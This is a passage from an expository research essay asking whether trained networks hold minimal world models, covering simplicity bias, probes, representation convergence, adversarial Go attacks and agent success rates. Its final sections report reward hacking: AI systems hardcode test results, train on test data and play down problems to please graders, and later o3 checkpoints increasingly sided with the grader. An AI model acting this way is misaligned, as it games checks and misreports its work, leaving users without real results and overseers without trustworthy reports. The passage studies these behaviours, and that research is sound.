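| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 62.1% | 76.5% |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 67.3% | 76.4% |

The randomly chosen networks do far better than the 10% expected from guessing, so the architecture contributes a lot. Networks trained by gradient descent do better still, by a margin that shrinks as the amount of data grows. These were small networks with about 76,000 weights that could each take only two values, and the relative contributions of architecture and gradient descent may be different in large models.

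The bias towards simple functions is neither universal nor always helpful. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) cites work on networks whose activation functions bias them towards complex functions. It also cites noisy datasets that transformers, the architecture behind most language models, fail to learn because their bias towards simple functions is so strong.

The simplicity of the function a network learns also depends on how much data it has. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) treats learning as a search for the shortest total description of the model and of the training labels given the model. Suppose a network has to tell water birds from land birds. A model that looks at the background takes 100 bits to describe, and one that looks at the bird takes 1,100, but the background model needs an extra 0.1 bits per photograph to correct its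 mistakes. The bird model therefore gives the shorter total only when there are more than 10,000 photographs. In experiments with coloured digits, networks switched between features as this rule predicts.

A preference for short programs can therefore lead to a shortcut instead of a world model. If the shortcut rarely fails on the agent's tasks, as in the mazes without loops, it is the minimal solution.

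### Simple functions in complicated networks

The function a network computes can be simple even if the network takes many bits to describe. In *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks* (2025), Abudy, Well and colleagues took small recurrent networks that perfectly predicted strings from artificial languages, reading one symbol at a time, and trained them further with gradient descent. For a language whose strings were a run of a's followed by equally many b's, the network's description grew from 274 bits to more than 5,500, with or without a penalty on large weights. Its predictions got slightly worse, ending at most 0.5% above the lowest possible loss on the test strings. For a similar language with a's, b's and c's, the description grew from 599 bits to about 20,000.

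Much of this growth comes from how they count bits. They write each weight as a fraction, so 1/10 takes few bits and 1117/50,000 takes many, and a tiny adjustment to a weight can add many bits. Rounding the weights might undo much of the growth with little loss of performance. But ordinary training did nothing to keep the descriptions short, while an evolutionary search that penalised description length kept them short. For strings of balanced brackets, that search kept the network at 113 bits, while searches that penalised the size of the weights ended at 753 and 1,140 bits.

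*Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (Musat, 2026) seems to suggest the opposite. It proves that the smallest weights that can compute a function correspond to the function's shortest program. If that program is K bits long, the total size of the weights, suitably scaled, approaches K / log₂ K as K grows. A million-bit program would need roughly 50,000 non-zero weights of the smallest allowed size. Each weight's value encodes only a fixed number of bits, but the choice of which connections have non-zero weights can encode many more.

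The two results are compatible because Musat allows only weights that are multiples of a fixed step. In Abudy and colleagues' networks, a small weight can contain a long string of digits, so penalizing its size doesn't limit the information it holds. Musat's theorem also covers only networks that apply the same layers repeatedly, and it describes the best possible weights, which training may not find.

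Altair's cap on program length is much easier to satisfy than a strict minimum. A language model with 70 billion 16-bit weights has about 1.1 trillion bits. A vocabulary of 50,000 words allows about 10⁴⁷ strings of ten words, so the model can't contain a table with an entry for each, but it could still be a very large collection of rules of thumb.

### Why a simple function doesn't imply a small memory

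Wentworth's and Nayebi's minimality conditions concern what an agent stores, and we can infer little about that from how simple its behaviour is. Suppose two networks each take a number from 0 to 9,999 and output whether it is even, which is a very simple function. One might pass a single bit from its first layer to its second, while the other passes on the whole number, about 13.3 bits, and checks the last digit at the end. Mingard and colleagues' measure gives both networks the same complexity because they compute the same function.

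Conversely, if the network has to determine whether the number is on an arbitrary list of 5,000 numbers, the second layer again needs only one bit, but the function takes nearly 10,000 bits to describe.

A bias towards simple functions also wouldn't obviously lead a network to delete information. Deleting it may take extra computation, and many modern networks have connections that carry each layer's input forward by default.

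### Do networks discard irrelevant information?

In 2017 Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Naftali Tishby reported that networks compress their inputs during training. They tracked I(X; T), the information a layer's activity T carries about the input X. The layers first learned to predict the labels. Then, over a longer phase, I(X; T) fell, and the network seemed to be discarding information that the labels didn't depend on. If this were true in general, training would push networks towards something like Wentworth's minimal memory.

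Andrew Saxe and colleagues soon found networks that generalised well without this second phase. According to *A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning* (2025), the phase appeared in networks with the tanh activation function, which flattens out at both ends, but not in those with ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Other researchers later found some compression in ReLU networks when the inputs contained irrelevant information.

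The measurements were also doubtful. If the input is continuous and the network is deterministic, I(X; T) is usually infinite, so it can't fall. Researchers got finite values by sorting activity into bins, which can make information seem lost when it isn't. For example, if a layer multiplies its input by 0.001, no information is lost, but all the values may land in one bin. *Lecture notes on Physics Informed Neural Networks, Neural Operators, and their applications* (2026) concludes that such estimates can measure how activity clusters rather than any loss of information.

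In *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks*, Nothnagel and Geiger (2026) avoided this problem by using neurons that are either on or off, which makes the information finite. They measured only layers narrow enough for reliable estimates, about ten neurons for a test set of 10,000 images. They trained 375 networks on four datasets. In most experiments with weight decay, a penalty on large weights, the information in a layer ended at least 25% below its peak. In one network trained on digits, it ended just above log₂ 10, or 3.3 bits, which suggests that the layer had nearly collapsed to one pattern per digit.

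That example is close to minimal, but compression didn't consistently go with better accuracy on new data. In the plotted examples, the information peaked in the first round of training, when random weights still produced nearly random patterns. Some of the decline may therefore be the loss of this initial randomness.

For larger networks, Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026), in *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, asked the narrower question of how well a simple decoder can reconstruct a layer's input from its output. In seven of the nine image classifiers they tested, the share of the input's variance that the decoder could recover fell from nearly 100% at the first layer whose filters cover more than one position to between 10% and 40% at the last such layer.

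Most of this loss seems to come from layers having too few output channels for the variation in their input. Layers with enough channels preserved nearly all of that variation, however deep they were. Compared with random weights, training made the input easier to recover in some networks and harder in others. A decoder can miss information that is present in a complicated form, so the figures are lower limits on how much information the layers preserve. These networks lose information as they compute an answer, but there is little sign that training removes irrelevant details wherever it can.

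Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, suspect that standard training also organises information badly, because it tends to split a single concept into disconnected pieces and entangle each piece with unrelated ones. They compared two networks that draw the same picture, one found by an open-ended search that people guided and the other trained by gradient descent. The second network's internal organisation was much messier.

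Duplication of this kind can still satisfy Wentworth's condition, because two copies of one bit have a joint entropy of only 1 bit. Storing a fact twice uses extra neurons and lengthens the program but adds no information. Kumar and colleagues' hypothesis is therefore mainly evidence against networks having short descriptions. Duplication also makes a memory harder to find, since the relevant state may be spread over many parts of the network.

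### Belief states and world states inside networks

Researchers can look for a posterior inside a network with a *probe*, a simple function trained to read some quantity from the network's internal activity. In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a transformer on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without showing it a board or the rules. A probe could recover the position of the pieces, and researchers later found that even a linear probe was enough. When Li and colleagues edited the network's internal version of the board, its predicted moves changed to match. The network therefore both represented the board and used it, which goes beyond having a recoverable model.

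Shai and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream*, trained transformers to predict symbols from a small random process with three hidden states. They then looked inside the transformers for the probabilities that an ideal observer would assign to those states. We can plot the three probabilities as a point in a triangle. As symbols arrive, the point jumps around and traces an intricate fractal. Shai and colleagues found a close copy of this fractal in a two-dimensional projection of the residual stream, the set of numbers that each layer of a transformer reads and adds to. More accurate copies were associated with better predictions.

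This is more than Wentworth's theorem guarantees, because the positions of the points reflect the probabilities themselves. The projection shows that the network keeps the posterior, but it ignores everything else in the residual stream, so it can't show whether the network keeps other information too.

Transformers also have little need to compress their input, because they can look back at every earlier symbol in their context. Wentworth's regulator, by contrast, loses access to its first data. A recurrent network is more like the regulator because it has to carry everything forward in a fixed number of neurons. *Factorization Regret mediates compositional generalization in latent space* (2026) studies recurrent networks that gather evidence about two hidden variables. A fully trained network kept its beliefs about the two separate, as an ideal Bayesian observer did. A network with random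 internal connections, where only the input and output weights were trained, mixed them up. So training can produce well-organised beliefs, at least on a small task.

A test for minimality must check whether a network treats equivalent histories alike. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa et al., 2024) does this with two tests that correspond to the two halves of Wentworth's theorem. The *compression* test checks whether the model allows the same continuations after two sequences that lead to the same state. The *distinction* test uses sequences that lead to different states, and checks whether the model identifies the continuations that are possible after one but not the other.

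They applied the tests to transformers trained on taxi routes through Manhattan. The models nearly always proposed a legal next turn, but often allowed different continuations after two routes to the same junction. Their internal states after those routes must then differ too, so the models haven't merged histories that a minimal memory would merge. Models trained on random routes did better than those trained on the shortest ones, as we would expect if a richer set of tasks forces a network to learn more of the map.

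These failures are consistent with the theorem, because a model that fails either test isn't optimal on every continuation. But they show that accurate next-step prediction implies little else about a model. In a 2025 follow-up, Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on simulated planetary orbits. It predicted the orbits well, but when they trained it further to output the forces on the planets, its answers didn't follow Newton's law of gravity.

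### Do different networks end up alike?

If successful networks had minimal memories, Nayebi's theorem would lead us to expect them to be alike. In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the *Platonic representation hypothesis*, that networks become more alike as they grow, even if some learn from text and others from images, because they converge on the same statistical model of reality. One way to test this is to give two networks the same inputs, find each input's nearest neighbours in each network's internal activity, and count how many of those neighbours the two networks share.

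*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger et al., 2026) showed that larger networks can score higher on similarity by chance. Researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two networks with 12 layers each give 144 comparisons, while two with 48 give 2,304, so the best match is likely to be higher even if the networks have nothing in common. Gröger and colleagues corrected for this by shuffling which inputs correspond and measuring how much similarity remained. After the correction, measures of overall similarity no longer rose much with size. Larger networks still shared more nearest neighbours, but the distances to those neighbours didn't show the same agreement.

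Two networks might therefore agree that a robin is closer to a sparrow than to a lorry, but not on how much closer. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) points out that the measures differ in what they compare as well as in scale, so the contrast between local and overall similarity is hard to interpret. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, show that the correction can remove a real trend when researchers apply it to the best match over layers. Whether networks converge on the same overall geometry is still unresolved.

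*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) considers the evidence for convergence overwhelming, but finds no consensus on what the representations converge to. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects to inferring a single underlying reality from similar representations, and suggests that some of the similarity may come from spurious correlations.

The scores don't measure what matters for Nayebi's theorem, because two networks can share most nearest neighbours without merging any inputs. Even perfect agreement would not show that networks are minimal, because networks that learn from similar data may retain the same useless details. Most of the tests also use vision and language models, and *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) says that convergence is largely unexplored in models that predict the effects of actions.

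## Are trained networks optimal, or close to it?

Most of the theorems also require good performance. Measuring regret requires both the agent's score and the best achievable one. A computer can calculate the best score for each goal in the 20-state environment that Richens and colleagues used, where trained agents failed some goals completely. Nobody can calculate the best score for writing software or running experiments, so researchers usually report a success rate, which is only a proxy.

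Suppose an agent completes 46% of its tasks. If a perfect agent could complete them all, the regret is 0.54. But if a fifth of the tasks are impossible, perhaps because a file is missing, a perfect agent would complete 80%. The regret is then 0.34, or about 0.43 as a fraction of the perfect agent's completion rate.

Another approach is to compare agents with people. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), from the research organisation METR, defines an agent's time horizon as the time people typically take on tasks that the agent completes in half of its attempts. If skilled people nearly always finish these tasks, the agent's regret on them is close to 0.5, whatever its horizon. An agent with a longer horizon reaches this level of regret only on longer tasks.

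Scores on standard tests are harder to interpret. The forum post *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y* argues that they may show which of two models is better, but not by how much. A ranking is not enough to establish a regret bound, which concerns the distance from the best possible score. The model abilities that matter for AI research are also "getting harder to measure", according to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026).

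### Superhuman Go programs lose to weak opponents

Researchers can put a lower bound on regret in Go. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an opponent to beat KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program. The opponent won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, mainly by getting KataGo to build a ring of stones that it then fails to protect from capture. Human experts can learn this attack, and it also works on other Go programs.

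Amateurs can beat this opponent, and a version of KataGo that later trained on the attack never lost to it. The best achievable win rate against it is therefore close to 100%, and the original KataGo's regret on the task of beating it was about 0.97.

A perfect player that played black and white equally often would win at least half its games against any opponent, so KataGo fell at least 47 percentage points short of what perfect play guarantees. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) points out that an attack gives only a lower limit on this shortfall. A stronger attack may exist, so failing to find one doesn't establish a worst-case bound.

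Tseng and colleagues tested three defences by training new attackers against each. They let each defended program search through 65,536 positions per move, although KataGo is already superhuman with 64.

| Defence | Win rate of a new attacker |
|---|---|
| Training on positions from known attacks (KataGo, May 2024) | 56% |
| Nine rounds of alternately training an attacker and a defender | 42% |
| Replacing the network's architecture with a transformer | 78% |

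Each attacker in the table used a new version of the ring attack. Another attacker found a different weakness, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no reason.

The defences did make attacks harder. A different attacker, using under 5% of the computing power that went into training the defender from the nine rounds, won 81% of games when that defender searched less, but only 4% when the defender searched 4,096 positions per move. *Beyond the Board*, an account of the same research, reports that one attacker's win rate against KataGo's December 2023 network fell from 65% to 27% as search increased from 4,096 positions to 65,536. Training a program against any one fixed attack also took little computing power, but none of the defences protected against attacks that the program hadn't encountered.

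If we treat each opponent as a task, these results are strong evidence against assuming a small worst-case bound for trained networks. Lu and colleagues' argument against uniform bounds depends on long goals or a lack of memory, but here a single ordinary game is enough. Changing the opponent changes the environment, so the results bear most directly on theorems about distribution shifts.

These results are also consistent with the theorems. Tseng and colleagues conclude that the programs fail to represent ring shapes, which amateurs easily learn to recognise. An agent that can't make a distinction must do badly on tasks that depend on it, but its average performance can still be excellent if those tasks are rare. A program that trains by playing against itself may rarely face an opponent that exploits rings.

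*When Actions Disappear* (2026) found a related weakness in agents that had learned poker and other games by playing against themselves. An adversary removed some of the agent's available actions. These removals were 2.2 times as damaging as random ones in a poker game with 50 states, and 4.8 times as damaging in one with 5,531. Further training didn't help the agents recover. But not all of the lost score is regret, because removing an agent's best action also lowers the best achievable score.

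### Average success depends on the mix of tasks

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's coding agents complete research tasks without human help. The table groups the estimates by how long the tasks would take a person, as reported in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

| Human time needed | March 2026 | October 2026 |
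|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success rates also varied by type of work. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks monitoring training runs for problems, but at 25% of tasks writing code to run finished models for users. An agent with these success rates would average 68% if four fifths of its tasks were monitoring and the rest were this kind of coding, but 36% if the proportions were reversed. OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed what they assign to agents, so the improvement since March may not reflect ability alone.

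The success rate also depends on how success is defined. According to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in an earlier OpenAI report had needed at least one human intervention. The same agents' success rate would therefore be more than twice as high if those tasks counted as successes than if only unassisted tasks did.

These agents are useful and improving quickly, but their regret is probably far above what the average-case theorems require. In Nayebi's bets, an agent with an average regret of 0.54 could bet wrongly more than half the time even when one outcome was certain. The comparison is rough, because research tasks aren't bets of this kind and some of the failed tasks may have been impossible. At this level of regret, we can't conclude from the theorem whether the agents have world models.

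### World models that fail on new goals

Some robots have a world model by design, so researchers can test it directly. *AnyGoal* (Nam, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) trained world models on recordings of experts doing four simulated tasks, then used the models to plan for new goals. The physics stayed the same, and individual positions and actions were within the range seen in training, but their combinations were unusual.

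In Push-T, one of the original tasks, the agent pushes a block into a target position. In the new task, Avoid-T, it only has to move around without touching the block. The table gives success rates for two models that learn from images and one that receives the true positions of everything relevant.

| Task | LeWorldModel (images) | Sensorimotor World Model (images) | Model given true positions |
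|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T (original) | 84.7% | 84.7% | 92.7% |
| Avoid-T | 27.3% | 85.3% | 100% |
| Stack-T | 46.0% | 32.0% | 70.7% |
| Insert-Peg (original) | 26.7% | 70.0% | 74.0% |
| Avoid-Peg | 28.0% | 74.0% | 92.0% |
| Extract-Peg | 6.0% | 24.0% | 16.7% |

LeWorldModel's failure on Avoid-T must come largely from how it processes images, because the model with true positions did the task perfectly. The Sensorimotor World Model, which also learns to infer which action led from one state to the next, succeeded at it too. But all three did much worse on Stack-T and Extract-Peg, which require precise contact with an object, so knowing the positions wasn't enough for those tasks.

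Nam and colleagues trace part of the problem to the experts' habits. If an expert picks action a in state s with probability π(a | s), then the recordings show the next state with probability

P(s′ | s) = Σ π(a | s) P(s′ | s, a), summed over all actions a.

Suppose the parcel robot's recordings show an expert who always takes the lift from the hall and reaches the top floor 80% of the time. A model that ignores the action and always predicts 80% fits these recordings perfectly. It also predicts 80% for the stairs, although the true figure is 60%.

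To look for this shortcut, Nam and colleagues kept the state fixed, replaced the expert's action with other actions, and measured how much the models' internal activity changed. The activity changed least where the experts' behaviour was most predictable. This suggests that the models partly predict what an expert would do instead of what the given action would cause, though a weak response to the action doesn't prove a prediction wrong.

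These models did well on their original tasks without learning dynamics that they could reuse, much as the wall-follower solves mazes without a map. Success on a new goal doesn't guarantee accurate predictions either. In a cube-moving task, the model with true positions succeeded 30% of the time on the original goal and 95% on a new one called Cube-Hop. Yet its prediction error over five steps was 14 times as large on the new goal, although the error on the original goal was very small. A planner only has to find one sequence of actions that works, and many sequences work when the goal is easy.

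### How consistent are language models' preferences?

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 language models to choose between pairs drawn from 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. The models had to answer "A" or "B". The researchers asked each question in both orders and combined the answers.

They then fitted a utility function that allows for noise. Each outcome x has a utility drawn from a normal distribution with mean μ(x) and variance σ²(x), and the model chooses x over y with probability

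Φ([μ(x) − μ(y)] / √[σ²(x) + σ²(y)]),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. If the means are 1 and 0 and both variances are 0.5, the model chooses x about 84% of the time.

More capable models had more consistent preferences by every measure in this part of the study. They gave more decisive answers, their choices formed fewer cycles, and the fitted utilities predicted their choices better. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that language models have value systems "in a meaningful sense", but the results fall short of the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms in several ways.

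#### Comparing the results with the axioms

In the largest models, fewer than 1% of randomly chosen triples of outcomes formed a cycle, compared with the 25% expected if preferences were random. But transitivity allows no cycles, and 500 outcomes form about 20.7 million triples. A rate of 0.5% would leave roughly 100,000 cycles, each of which someone could in principle use as a money pump.

The test of completeness is less convincing, because it measures how decisively a model chooses when it can't decline. A model with a preferential gap between an egg and an album might choose each half the time, even after someone adds a dollar to the egg. The fitted function can fit this behavior by giving both outcomes a large variance, so that a small change in the mean makes little difference and the gap looks like noise. Offering slightly improved versions of the same option would be a better test.

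Combining the two orders can also hide inconsistency. A model that always picks the first option ends up with a 50% preference for each, which looks like indifference. That description is accurate if order only breaks ties. But if the model picked the first option even when it cost a little more, someone could charge it to swap the egg for the album and back by changing which came first.

Mazeika and colleagues tested independence by comparing a lottery's fitted utility with the average utility of its possible outcomes. The difference was smaller in more capable models, both for lotteries with stated probabilities and for events such as elections, where the model had to judge the probabilities itself. A remaining difference doesn't necessarily mean that the model violates the axiom. The fitted scale reflects how often the model chooses one outcome over another, and that scale may not match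 the one that explains its attitude to risk. A more direct test would use pairs of choices that no utility function fits, like the earlier example with $1 million and a coin toss for $3 million.

#### From stated preferences to decisions

A model may not act on the preferences it states. Mazeika and colleagues asked models open-ended questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire, and checked whether each answer was the option with the highest fitted utility. The largest models chose that option just over 60% of the time, whereas an exact maximiser would always choose it. This percentage doesn't measure regret, because the other answers may have been almost as good or much worse.

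A model's answers also depend on how a question is worded. In forced choices, OpenAI's GPT-4o valued one life in Japan as much as roughly ten in the United States. When asked directly, the same model may deny valuing people from one country more than those from another. A single utility function would have to account for both answers.

GPT-4o's choices about money over time raise another problem. They closely fit *hyperbolic discounting*, in which a reward n months away is worth 1/(1 + kn) of its immediate value, and the fit improved in more capable models. Suppose k is 0.1. The agent prefers $1,000 now to $1,080 in a month, because the $1,080 is worth only about $982 to it now. But it prefers $1,080 in 13 months to $1,000 in 12, because these are worth about $470 and $455. A year later, it will prefer the $1,000. Its preferences satisfy the axioms at each time, but it might pay to choose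 the later reward and then pay again to undo that choice. Mazeika and colleagues always offered $1,000 immediately as one of the options, so they didn't test for this reversal.

Exploitation of this kind probably didn't make the larger models more consistent. Mazeika and colleagues found that more capable models also have more similar utilities, and suggest that overlapping training data is a driving factor. A model that learned from what people write would pick up many of their rankings without losing anything to a money pump. So growing consistency alone is not evidence of the selection pressure described in coherence arguments.

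Some evidence suggests that models represent these utilities. A probe could predict them from the models' internal activity, and in larger models it was nearly as accurate as the directly fitted utilities. This shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it to decide.

The study also found, on power-seeking, that more capable models were increasingly opposed to outcomes that would give an AI coercive power, although some capable models were exceptions. The models' preference for non-coercive power was moderate and didn't change with capability. These are stated preferences, but they illustrate why counting possible reward functions can't replace measuring what training produces.

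### What reinforcement learning selects

A trained agent can be close to optimal by one measure and far from it by another. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* notes that current AI systems routinely write the expected test results into their code, train on test data or play down problems to score well. If a grader checks a program on ten inputs, a program that lists the ten answers has zero regret on the grader's score, but it may have the highest possible regret on the task the user intended. To apply a theorem to such an agent, we need to know which measure it does well on.

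During training, the two standards often give the same result. Apollo Research's *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) explains that a model pursuing the grader's approval behaves the same as one pursuing the intended objective whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. Similarly, because the coin was at the end of every CoinRun training level, an agent that sought the coin behaved like one that sought the end of the level.

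Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, separated the two motives by changing what models believe. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a single reinforcement learning run without safety training, and trained them on synthetic documents describing a grader that favoured one kind of behaviour and users or developers who wanted another. They measured how often each version behaved in each way. Later versions more often did what the grader favoured.

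This is better evidence than an isolated case of cheating, because the models had information about both parties' wishes. Better memory of the documents would not by itself make a later version favour the grader. But the result comes from one run of one model, and siding with the grader more often doesn't mean that a model always seeks reward. A model whose behaviour follows its beliefs about the grader is also retargetable, at least loosely, because changing those beliefs redirects its behaviour.

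Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that several related motivations are at least as plausible as a desire for reward. A model that wants high reward and a model that wants developers to keep using it both have reason to score well in training, so low regret there can't show which motivation a model has. Redwood Research also describes the current pattern of misbehaviour as "still somewhat incoherent", which is another reason not to attribute a single fixed goal to these systems.

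#### Varied training and broad task families

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) offers a mathematical framework for explaining why some traits spread during reinforcement learning. The framework predicts that, with the same amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward.

An example shows why we might expect this. Suppose training consists of 10,000 attempts, and each environment has its own trick that a model can learn after 100 attempts in that environment. With ten environments, the model gets 1,000 attempts in each, enough to learn every trick. With 1,000 environments, it gets only ten attempts in each, so it learns none of the tricks. But a strategy such as "work out what the grader checks and do that" can benefit from all 10,000 attempts in both cases.

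The theorems also connect a broad task family with something general inside the agent, but for a different reason. In the theorem of Richens and colleagues, any policy that does well on all the goals must contain the information in a world model, however the agent acquired the policy. Seeking reward isn't necessary for success, because an agent that pursued the intended objective would do as well as a reward-seeking one wherever the grader rewarded that objective. The framework is therefore about which of several successful strategies training will favour.

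That depends on how much training there is. In the example, a model with 1,000 attempts in each of the 1,000 environments could learn all the tricks, and the general strategy would lose much of its advantage. The theorems apply only to the finished policy, so their conclusions are the same however much training it took to learn.

The theorems also need the environments to vary in particular ways. For the device that bets on rain, a thousand environments would be no better than one if every ticket cost 0.5. Even if varied training produces a general strategy, the agent may carry it out badly. It could seek reward in every environment and still have too much regret for any of the theorems to apply.
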